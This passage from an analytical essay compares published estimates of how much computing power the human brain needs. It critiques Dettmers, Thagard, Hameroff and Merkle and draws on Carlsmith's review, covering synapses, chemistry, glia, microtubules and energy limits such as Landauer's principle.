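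Dettmers uses the same inflated firing rate as Kurzweil, 200 spikes per second. At one spike per second, the product falls to 5 × 10^18. As with Kurzweil's figure for copying a person, the 200 is easier to defend as the number of times per second that a program updates each neuron.

That reading conflicts with the five time steps. Dettmers derives them from the 80 to 200 milliseconds it takes to recognise an object consciously, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames a second. At 200 updates a second, five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. Using 30 updates a second would lower the estimate to 1.6 × 10^20, while keeping 200 and covering the full 80 to 200 milliseconds would raise it above 10^22. But recognition time is a poor guide to how many steps a single neuron needs, because the signal passes through many neurons in turn. Spieler and colleagues found that memory units with a timescale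 of about 25 milliseconds were enough for their cell, so five steps may be roughly right by coincidence.

### The weight of the cerebellum

Dettmers claims that the cerebellum carries out "almost all computation" in the brain, although the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the cortex, carries out almost all the important functions. The multiplication gives every neuron the same 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, so the cerebellum accounts for most of the computation only because it has most of the neurons. Those figures cannot be right for granule cells. Dettmers himself says the brain has 50 billion of them, each with about 15 synapses and 12 branches.

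He also describes about 100 million Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output neurons, with 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches each. The table applies his method to each group separately, assuming the cerebrum has a quarter of the brain's neurons. The last column gives the result if the program handles each synapse and each branch once per update, instead of every combination of the two, and does not multiply by past time steps.

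| Cells | Number | Synapses × branches per cell | Total by Dettmers's method | Total if synapses and branches are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 5 × 10^10 | 15 × 12 | 4.5 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Purkinje cells | 10^8 | 100,000 × 10,000 | 5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Neurons of the cerebrum | 2 × 10^10 | 10,000 × 250 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^16 |

Dettmers's method multiplies a neuron's synapses by its branches. By this method, the cerebellum's Purkinje cells do two thirds of the brain's computing, even though they are about 0.1% of its neurons. If synapses and branches are added instead, the Purkinje cells' share drops to about 5% and the cerebrum's rises to more than 90%. The claim that the cerebellum does most of the brain's computing therefore depends on the choice to multiply.

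### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes's main objection, published in 2021, is to that multiplication. It implies that the program does a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch of the neuron, although most branches have nothing to do with a given synapse. Byrnes expects a sensible program to work in stages, first calculating each synapse's effect, then combining the effects on each branch, and then combining the branches at the cell body. The calculation for the cell body might depend on whether a dendrite is spiking, but it doesn't need the state of each synapse on that dendrite.

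Byrnes objects to the way Dettmers counts time steps for a similar reason. Dettmers pairs each of a synapse's five most recent steps with each of a branch's five, which multiplies the total by 25. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it at every step, so earlier steps would add little computation. Finally, most synapses have received no spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, and skipping them would reduce the computation by another factor of ten or so. Altogether, Byrnes's rough count is about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat 10^21 divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, because he is only arguing against Dettmers's figure. For an estimate, he defers to Carlsmith's review.

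Byrnes reasoned from how a program ought to work, and he admitted he had no experience simulating neurons. But the ELM, published two years later, works much as he suggested. The Branch-ELM adds up the synaptic inputs on each branch before combining the branches, and it keeps a running state instead of reprocessing past inputs. Dettmers's estimate works out to 1.25 × 10^10 operations per second for each neuron, close to the 2 × 10^10 of the convolutional network. The Branch-ELM needs almost 800 times fewer operations than Dettmers estimated, even though it updates five times as often.

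Dettmers preferred convolution to stepping a neuron's equations forward in time. He acknowledged that stepping takes much less computing, but thought that it generally made learning useful parameters impossible, and that a simulation built this way therefore could not form meaningful memories. The ELM is a counterexample, at least for a single cell. It steps its state forward in time, and Spieler and colleagues trained it with backpropagation, the standard method for deep networks.

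In December 2025, Byrnes added to the reply that he had written it when he was just getting started in neuroscience, and that he no longer endorsed many of the details in its first section. That section had cited two brain-inspired models of vision as signs that the brain's algorithms need a lot of computing by the ordinary standards of 2021, but had left open whether they need a lot by the standards of large data centres. He still stood by everything from the analysis of Dettmers's calculation onwards, and was more confident in it than ever.

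### Why 10^21 is not a lower bound

Dettmers calls 10^21 a lower bound because his model leaves out a dozen processes, including signals that travel back into the dendrites, gene regulation and glia. Adding them would increase the computing that his kind of model needs, but other methods might do the brain's job with less. With the ELM, even copying a neuron's spikes can take far fewer operations than his method uses.

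He does argue that no method would need much less computing. He reasons that the brain uses so many calories that evolution must have optimised it ruthlessly, and that people who do not yet understand how it learns are naive to expect to do better. But evolution was optimising for energy and space in living tissue. A design that uses little of either may still be inefficient to copy on a digital computer, which can use shortcuts that cells cannot. One example, raised in the discussion of Byrnes's reply, is that a computer can calculate a large convolution much faster with the fast Fourier transform than by multiplying everything out.

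Dettmers also considers the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying the details of birds. He agrees that artificial intelligence need not copy every detail of the brain, and says the real question is which details it can leave out. Spieler and colleagues' results show that the electrical behaviour of one rat neuron can be reproduced with far less detail than 639 compartments. The results don't show whether the chemical processes on Dettmers's list can be left out, because the compartment model the team imitated also omits most of them.

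## Chemical signals, glia and microtubules

Before Dettmers, Thagard (2002) had objected that Kurzweil left out the brain's chemistry. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, he argued that brains compute with molecules as well as spikes, and that Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates were therefore far too low.

Thagard treats each cell as a small computer. Its inputs are molecules that bind to receptor proteins on its surface, and its outputs are the molecules it releases. Between input and output, proteins switch one another on and off, and one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. Chemical signals also connect neurons that share no synapse. For example, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, can release a hormone that leads the adrenal glands to release other hormones, which travel through the blood to the brain and change which neurons fire.

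Thagard argues that this affects reasoning as well as moods, because reasoning depends on emotion. He cites patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio whose brain damage had cut the links between areas for thought and areas for emotion. They kept their verbal and mathematical abilities but made very poor decisions.

This is good evidence that a brain without its chemistry would behave differently, but not that the chemistry takes much computing to model. One of Thagard's examples is caffeine, which helps people solve problems by blocking a signalling chemical called adenosine. Caffeine acts on neurons throughout the brain, yet modelling its effect might take little more than one number for the dose.

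Thagard estimates 10^23 calculations per second, though Carlsmith lists his estimate as 10^21. Thagard multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons, and then by a million, his guess at how many neurons a single hormone-releasing neuron can influence. But a billion times 100 billion is 10^20, not the 10^17 he prints, so his inputs give 10^26. A worse problem is that none of the inputs is a rate. Their product is a number of calculations per second only if every protein in the brain affects a million neurons once a second, and most proteins send no signals to other cells.

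Thagard concedes that counting each protein as a processor may not be legitimate. He also thinks engineers may build very intelligent computers by other means, as IBM did for chess, though he doubts that such computers would have all of a person's mental capacities. His argument therefore applies more to copying a brain than to matching its performance at particular tasks.

### Slow signals need few updates

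Carlsmith accepts that chemical signals matter to what brains do, but he thinks they probably don't add much to the computing already needed for synapses, mainly because most of these signals are slow and affect many cells at once.

Neuropeptides are a large family of signalling molecules that includes oxytocin. Nearly all of them bind to receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell, with effects that last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. At a fast synapse, by contrast, the signalling chemical opens an ion channel directly, within about two milliseconds. Neuropeptides can also drift hundreds of micrometres before they break down. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig, whom Carlsmith quotes, call them "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. Many neuromodulators act in a similar way.

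Tracking neuropeptides might add little computation. Suppose a model includes 100 of them. Leng and Ludwig estimate that a nerve ending may fire about 400 times for each packet of peptide it releases. Because the molecules spread so far, the model can divide the brain into about 1.4 × 10^9 cubes, each 100 micrometres wide, and keep one concentration per peptide in each cube. The table is based on the assumptions that neurons fire once per second, all 10^15 synapses release peptides, and each neuron responds to ten peptides.

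| Step | Quantity | Operations each | Updates per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10^15 synapses | 1 | 1/400 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| Spread and breakdown | 1.4 × 10^11 concentrations | 20 | 1 | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Response | 8.6 × 10^11 receptor systems | 10 | 1 | 8.6 × 10^12 |

The total is about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second, or 1.4% of the 10^15 that the same synapses need at one operation per spike. Updating the concentrations and responses 10,000 times a second, the rate used for chemistry in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, would raise the total to about 10^17.

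Gene expression, the process by which a cell uses its genes to make proteins, is slower still. Biologists call a change rapid if it takes minutes. According to Thagard, a typical cell has about 10,000 kinds of protein. A model that tracked the amount of each kind in all 86 billion neurons, and used ten operations to update each amount once a minute, would need 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

The growth and loss of synapses adds even less computation. Carlsmith cites a 2005 study of adult mice in which 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses changed in two weeks, that would be about 40 million changes a second. Even at a million operations per change, the total would be only about 4 × 10^13 operations a second.

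### Electrical synapses and glia

This reply doesn't apply to electrical synapses, because their signals are too fast. At these synapses, channels called gap junctions connect two cells directly, and current passes through in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions and without any spike. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program therefore has to update the connection at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and an average of one spike per second, an electrical synapse needs 1,000 times as many updates as a chemical one. If one synapse in a thousand were electrical, electrical synapses would account for about half of all updates.

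Each update is simple because the current is roughly proportional to the difference between the two voltages. If every neuron has ten electrical connections, or 4.3 × 10^11 in all, and each connection takes four operations per millisecond, the total is 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second. That is about four times what integrate-and-fire neurons need, but below Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16.

Glia once seemed a much bigger omission. Thagard wrote that they outnumber neurons by 10 to 50 times, but better counts, which Carlsmith reviews, put the ratio at about one to one. The best evidence that glia play a role in computing concerns astrocytes, star-shaped glia whose thin arms wrap around synapses. Signalling chemicals raise the calcium level inside an astrocyte, which can then release chemicals that affect nearby neurons. Carlsmith cites a 2019 zebrafish study in which Yu Mu and colleagues found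 that astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are not working, and then change its behaviour.

The fastest known astrocyte responses come about 120 milliseconds after a neural event, and others take seconds. Astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40% of glia, so the brain has at most about 34 billion astrocytes. If a model treats each one as a single unit and updates it ten times a second, using 1,000 operations per update, simulating 34 billion of them takes 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

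However, activity at a single synapse can raise calcium in just one small part of an astrocyte. A model that tracks a separate calcium level beside each of 10^15 synapses, using five operations per update and ten updates a second, needs 5 × 10^16 operations per second. That is about 150 times as much, although the astrocytes respond no faster.

Carlsmith doubts that glia do most of the brain's information processing, partly because one estimate suggests that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. This is reasonable evidence about how much signalling glia do, but weaker evidence about how much computing it would take to emulate them. As Carlsmith points out, a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of computing to simulate.

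Electric fields and changes in blood flow probably add less to the computing needed, partly because both act on groups of cells. The fields created by active neurons shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. Carlsmith warns, however, that modelling these fields could take a lot of computing. Changes in blood flow might also influence neurons, but they take hundreds of milliseconds and affect a whole column of cortex at once.

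### Separate chemistry at every synapse

The chemistry that changes a synapse's strength is the hardest to dismiss. In a common simple model, a synapse strengthens if the receiving neuron fires just after a spike arrives and weakens if it fires just before. Rules like this take roughly three to five operations per update. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event would cover learning. At 10^15 synaptic events per second, that is at most 10^17 operations per second.

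These figures apply only if a program can ignore a synapse between spikes. In the simple model, the stored record of each synapse's recent activity fades exponentially, so when the next spike arrives, the program can calculate in one step how far the record has faded. But in a real synapse, dozens of substances react with one another, and usually no formula gives their concentrations a second later. A program that models those reactions has to follow them step by step, even between spikes.

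An emulation may also have to track chemical substances separately at each synapse. Many synapses sit on spines, whose narrow necks slow the exchange of molecules with the rest of the dendrite, so neighbouring synapses can differ chemically. Tracking 30 substances at each of 10^15 synapses, with ten operations per substance, takes 3 × 10^17 operations per update. At about 33 updates per second, the total reaches Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 operations per second for copying a person. Some reactions probably need more frequent updates, because learning can depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. With 1,000 substances per synapse, even one update per second takes 10^19 operations.

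The argument that slow processes take little computing fails here. It works for neuropeptides because the model can use large cubes as well as long time steps. With small cubes, even slow processes can require a great deal of computing.

Thirty substances may also be too few, because one protein complex can take many forms. CaMKII, an enzyme with a role in memory, has 12 subunits. If each one either carries a phosphate group or does not, the complex has 2^12, or 4,096, possible forms (fewer if equivalent arrangements count once). A model that tracks the concentration of every form needs a separate value for each. A program can instead store only the current state of each individual complex, but then it has to track a lot of complexes.

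Upinder Bhalla, a neuroscientist who models these reactions, made a much lower estimate in 2014. Carlsmith reports it as about a million chemical "computations" per second in each neuron, or roughly 10^17 per second for the brain. Even if each computation took ten operations, the total would be only a tenth of Kurzweil's higher figure.

Simpler models may also do the same job. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that a synapse needs several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, to learn new things without overwriting old ones. When Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables to each synapse of an artificial network, the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

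Carlsmith concludes that learning probably takes no more than 100 operations per synaptic event, and adds that being unable to rule out a higher figure is no reason to make it the best guess. That reasoning is fair for a system that only has to match the brain's abilities, but it is less reassuring for an emulation, because some of a person's memories might be stored in chemical states that a simpler model of learning would leave out.

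### Hameroff's count of tubulins

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, reached much higher figures by counting only tubulin, the protein that forms the walls of microtubules, usually in 13 columns. Biologists know microtubules mainly as scaffolding and as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo through the cell. In his memoir *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), Hameroff recalls wondering as a medical student whether microtubules were computers.

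Hameroff and several physicists later simulated microtubules as cellular automata, grids in which all units update at the same time, each following a rule based on its neighbours' states. In the simulations, each tubulin had two possible states, and the electrical forces from its six neighbours determined its next state. Patterns of states moved along the simulated microtubule and interacted, and a simulated pair of connected microtubules could learn.

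If real tubulins work this way, each switch counts as an operation:

operations per second = tubulins per neuron × switches per second × neurons.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff (1998) used ten million tubulins per neuron, each switching once a nanosecond, and got 10^27 for the brain. He used the same inputs in *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (KurzweilAI, 2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website. Later versions use a billion tubulins that switch ten million times a second. These include the versions in Hameroff's *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012), in the memoir, and in Hameroff and Penrose (2014), written with the physicist Roger Penrose. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* (Hameroff, 2022) gives a range for the number of tubulins but only the top of the resulting range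 for the brain. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a talk in which Hameroff gave 10^25, without saying how he got it.

| Version | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Total for 10^11 neurons | Hameroff's synapse-based figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^27 | 10^17 |
| 2001 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^27 | 10^18 |
| 2009 talk | not reported | not reported | 10^25 | not reported |
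| 2012 and 2014 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^27 | 10^16 |
| 2022 | 10^7 to 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^25 to 10^27 | 10^16 |

Between 1998 and 2012, the estimated number of tubulins rose a hundredfold and the estimated switching rate fell a hundredfold, so the total stayed at 10^27. This makes the total look more stable than it is. Multiplying the two low values gives 10^25, which may be where the 2009 figure came from, and multiplying the two high values gives 10^29.

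For a large neuron, a billion tubulins is more plausible than ten million. A tubulin is about 8 nanometres long and a microtubule is typically 13 tubulins around, so ten million tubulins make only about 6 millimetres of microtubule, while a billion make about 60 centimetres. A large cortical neuron has many millimetres of dendrites, with many microtubules running side by side. But most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells, and a billion is probably far too many for those.

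Hameroff also changed his account of what switches. In 1998 he said it was the protein's shape, but by 2014 he and Penrose favoured a magnetic state related to electron spin, with almost no change in shape.

Hameroff calculated these totals for ordinary switching, so none of them depends on quantum physics. He turned to quantum theory because he thought no amount of ordinary computing would explain consciousness. The totals understate what a simulation would need, because adding up the forces from six neighbours takes a dozen or so operations per switch. Including those operations would raise the 10^27 total to more than 10^28.

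### Do tubulins switch like logic elements?

Hameroff often mentions *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims, finds food and avoids obstacles without synapses. Its behavior shows that a cell can process information without a nervous system, but not that its tubulins do the processing. When a paramecium hits an obstacle, channels in its membrane let in calcium, which makes it swim backwards. Thagard's networks of reacting proteins are another possible mechanism.

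More direct evidence comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that single microtubules conduct alternating current especially well at certain frequencies, some in the megahertz and gigahertz ranges. This suggests that something in a microtubule can respond as fast as Hameroff's model requires. However, many objects resonate without computing anything. The model also requires each tubulin to hold one of two states long enough for its neighbours to respond, and resonance is not evidence that tubulins do this.

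Hameroff cites another experiment, on cultured neurons, as evidence that fast oscillations in microtubules regulate which branches of an axon fire. If other laboratories confirm this result, microtubules affect the signals neurons send to one another. But billions of tubulins oscillating together might have that effect without each performing a separate computation, and a model could then represent the oscillation with a few variables.

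The evidence for shape changes is weaker. The 1998 paper mentions that one half of a tubulin can tilt by about 30 degrees, but tubulins bend like this mainly when microtubules disassemble. Within an intact microtubule, a tubulin normally splits its one available molecule of GTP, which supplies energy, and can't replace it until the tubulin leaves the microtubule. It is hard to see how that process could drive ten million switches a second.

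The movements listed in the 2001 essay are also much too slow to produce 10^27 operations per second. Microtubules vibrate 100 to 650 times a second, and kinks travel along them at about 2,000 tubulins per second. If tubulins switched 650 times a second, even a billion per neuron would give the brain only 6.5 × 10^22 operations per second, about 15,000 times fewer.

Microtubules might instead store information. Cells attach chemical groups to particular tubulins, and Hameroff suggests that CaMKII writes memories into microtubules this way. The review *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* still describes memory in microtubules as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right and each of 10^20 tubulins stores one bit, an emulation would need about 12.5 million terabytes of memory. That is over 1,000 times the roadmap's figure for a model with ion channels and compartments.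 The emulation would not need 10^27 operations per second, because the stored bits would change only when the brain learns something.

Another reason for doubt is that a neuron fires only about one spike per second on average, while Hameroff's figures have it performing 10^16 operations in that time. This is possible in principle, since a short output can require a lot of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a number of about 800 bits that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. But nobody has identified a task for neurons that would need nearly as much computing as Hameroff's figures imply. The brain's energy supply is a separate obstacle, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* estimates that a classically operating brain could process at most 6 × 10^20 bits per second.

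### Kurzweil's answer

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil discusses microtubules mainly as part of Hameroff and Penrose's theory that they are quantum computers. He replies that there is no good evidence for this, and that if brains did use such effects, engineers could build machines that used them too. Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, recalls a conference at which the usually mild-mannered Kurzweil made a point of saying the theory was totally wrong.

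Neither reply deals with the count of ordinary switches, which Hameroff says pushed the target for AI "far into the future". Kurzweil's method of scaling up from brain regions answers it better. If each neuron performs 10^16 operations per second, the 10^8 neurons that Kurzweil assigned to locating sounds perform 10^24. Watts estimated that a program could locate sounds as well as a person does with 10^11. Unless Watts's estimate was too low by a factor of around ten trillion, a machine can do that job without reproducing what the microtubules do.

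Hameroff could reply that microtubules produce consciousness and are not needed for locating sounds. His count would then matter to someone trying to copy a conscious mind, if tubulins switch as he proposes, but not to someone building a machine that only has to do what people do.

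## Arguments that the lower figures are enough

Carlsmith made the fullest case that the lower figures are enough to match human abilities, in a 2020 review for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

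These probabilities are personal judgements, and they allow for much more than 10^15. But Dettmers's 10^21 is at the edge of what Carlsmith finds plausible, and Hameroff's 10^27 is a million times higher.

He defines a task as turning given inputs into suitable outputs, such as writing a program within an hour to solve a complex problem, or reviewing, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature*. The computing has to be enough for any task a typical brain can do, including learning to do new things over a long period.

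### Adding up the brain's signals

Carlsmith relies most on an estimate built up from the brain's mechanisms. He reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

| Process | Factors | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations | 10^13 to 10^17 |
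| Whether each neuron fires | 10^11 neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | The same spikes × up to 100 operations | Up to 10^17 |
| Other signals, such as neuropeptides and glia | No separate calculation | Little extra |

The low estimate for synapses is one operation, to add the synaptic weight. The high estimate is 100, which covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 operations for a synapse's response over the 20 milliseconds after a spike and at least 10 more for learning. The low estimate for firing assumes the simple threshold function of an artificial neural network, at one operation every 10 milliseconds. The high estimate assumes a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with a single compartment.

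Learning might only double the computing an emulation needs, judging by how most AI systems train. Each learning step works backwards through the network and takes about as much computing as running it forwards.

The first two ranges match because of how Carlsmith chose them, not because separate lines of evidence agree. He started with one operation per spike, then considered what 10 or 100 operations would cover. He calls his choice of low and high values unprincipled. He also says that a firing rate of 10 spikes per second, which he doubts but does not rule out, would raise the upper figures for synapses tenfold.

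His largest uncertainty about firing is how much computation dendrites add. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested why they might add little. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 operations. The total is 1,010 operations. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the total is 1,120. A branching tree can't have more nonlinear functions than inputs, so dendrites can raise the total at most about elevenfold.

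The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas the table counts only the spikes that arrive. At one spike per second per input, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond. If it has 100 branches and each takes 11 operations every millisecond, the branches need 1,100 operations for each operation spent on spikes. For 10^11 neurons, that is 1.1 × 10^17 operations per second, just above the top of the range and close to the 2 to 3 × 10^17 that the Branch-ELM, the compact model of a rat neuron, would need for the whole cortex.

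### Do simple models leave out anything useful?

A locust has a neuron that helps it jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think that the electrical processes in this neuron's dendrites and cell body amount to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program can do this math in a handful of operations, far fewer than it would need to simulate the neuron's membrane.

Another well-studied circuit has about 30 neurons and produces the rhythm that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Single-compartment models reproduce this rhythm, and very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also keeps changes between modes of operation smooth, which most models fail to capture.

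These examples are encouraging, but researchers understand both circuits partly because their functions are simple and easy to observe. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, warned about this selection effect. He said in 2020 that no model captured even half of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system, although researchers have had a map of the connections between its roughly 300 neurons since 1986. A shortage of computing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, so the worm is better evidence that neuroscientists don't yet know what a model should include than that the model needs to be large.

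The estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same method to a computer chip as if nobody understood how it worked. Nvidia's V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Allowing one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, about 200,000 times more than the roughly 10^14 the chip actually performs.

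The brain may also be redundant in ways a computer would not need to copy. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because many unreliable cells are needed to represent one quantity. A computer could store that quantity once. Carlsmith says this redundancy would be his first topic for further research. The saving may be smaller than these results suggest, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and neural activity might vary in more ways during harder ones.

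He finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it.

### Comparing brain regions with artificial networks

A second approach is to scale up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's job, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith found that scaling up from neural networks trained to predict the firing of retinal cells gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He gives this estimate little weight, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

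He also made an estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, labels a picture with about 10^9 operations. Given five guesses from 1,000 categories, it includes the right one about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To extend this figure to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the brain's capacity goes into this kind of recognition, and how much larger a classifier would have to be to recognise things as well as people really do.

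| | Share of the brain's capacity | Extra computing to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and he compares the first guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, a leading program of the time for locating several objects in one picture, used 300 times as many operations as the classifier. Using it instead would raise the middle row to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18.

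Language models now offer a more direct comparison, because they write complex programs, one of his own example tasks. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment it writes needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment. At 100 fragments a second, that is 2 × 10^13 operations per second, near the bottom of his range. This figure doesn't cover everything a brain does, such as controlling a body and learning for decades, but it is strong evidence against any claim that writing software takes 10^21 operations per second.

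### The least energy a computation can use

Physics offers a way to limit the brain's computing without knowing how the brain works. To erase a bit is to force a memory element into a known state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory element becomes more ordered. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

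E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The brain is at about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit costs at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

(Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used less than half the correct energy per bit.)

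Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it takes two numbers and leaves only one. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so the brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 10^21 such operations per second. The intermediate steps erase more. In an efficient digital design, an 8-bit multiplication erases about 512 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 per second.

Hameroff's count of tubulin switches is far above all of these limits. If each of 10^27 switches a second erased one bit, the brain would need at least

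10^27 × 3 × 10^-21 = 3 × 10^6 watts,

or 3 megawatts, about 150,000 times what it uses. Even the 10^25 at the bottom of his later range would need 30 kilowatts. To fit 10^27 switches into 20 watts, tubulins could erase no more than one bit for every 150,000 switches or so.

In theory, any computation can run reversibly, with a manageable increase in memory and time. A reversible computation erases nothing, because its output always contains enough information to work out its input, so Landauer's minimum does not apply to it. For example, a program can make multiplication reversible by keeping one of the two numbers along with the product, as long as the number it keeps isn't zero.

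But reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also wastes almost none. Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computers, thinks that useful ones would need devices far more precise than today's best. He told Carlsmith that he saw no evidence of anything similar in biology, although some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing. The rule in Hameroff's simulations does not look reversible either. Each tubulin's next state depends on its neighbours, and most rules of that kind destroy information because several different patterns lead to the same next pattern.

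The brain's known signals use far more energy than the physical minimum. Carlsmith cites Lennie's estimate that a spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. That is roughly 2.6 × 10^-10 joules, almost 90 billion times the minimum for erasing one bit.

### What the energy limit does not show

Landauer's limit applies to what the brain does, not to what a computer must do to simulate it. A sealed litre of air at room temperature uses no power, yet its molecules collide about 10^32 times per second. A program that followed every collision would need more than 10^32 operations per second. Similarly, a simulation of the brain's protein complexes might take the 10^27 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, even though the brain uses only 20 watts. The limit counts against Hameroff because he claims that the brain itself performs 10^27 operations per second.

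To get a limit on the computing needed for human tasks, one must also assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one floating-point operation is enough to reproduce that step. Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, two physicists Carlsmith consulted, expected both assumptions to be roughly true. Riedel reasoned that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and what matters may be whether to dodge a rock left or right. Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, was less sure about the first assumption. He pointed out that if evolution ever had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

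Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably below the limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He is persuaded more by biological evidence of how much energy the brain's parts waste, which doesn't depend much on Landauer's principle.

### The energy of a nerve impulse

Merkle had used the brain's energy in 1989 to get a much tighter limit, by starting from what its signals actually cost. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that then has to recharge, like a small capacitor. Merkle put its capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage change at 0.11 volts:

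½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

He assumed that 10 watts of the brain's power go into useful computing, which allows at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and that in this time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses. That is at most about one synapse per millimetre, so the brain performs at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. From this and his other estimates, he concluded that the brain's raw computing power is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

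The conversion from jumps to synapses is the weak step. With one synapse per millimetre, a neuron whose axon forms 10,000 synapses would need ten metres of axon, far more than a typical cortical neuron has. Synapses on cortical axons are much closer together, which would raise the total. But Merkle chose small, insulated fibres, and others use more energy per millimetre, which would lower it.

Using Lennie's figure for the energy per spike avoids the conversion. At 2.6 × 10^-10 joules each, 20 watts would power about 8 × 10^10 spikes per second, or one per neuron, if the brain used all its energy on spikes and every neuron needed as much energy as a cortical one. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, that comes to between 8 × 10^13 and 8 × 10^14 synaptic events per second.

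The brain's energy use therefore supports the low counts of synaptic events fairly well. It does not determine how many operations a program needs for each event, so a critic who thinks that each one sets off complicated chemistry can accept Merkle's limit and still argue that emulation needs far more computing.

### How fast the brain can move information

The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information between their parts. Engineers try to balance a computer's communication with its arithmetic, because processors that have to wait for data sit idle part of the time. If brains have a similar balance, the speed of their internal communication is some evidence of how much computing they do.

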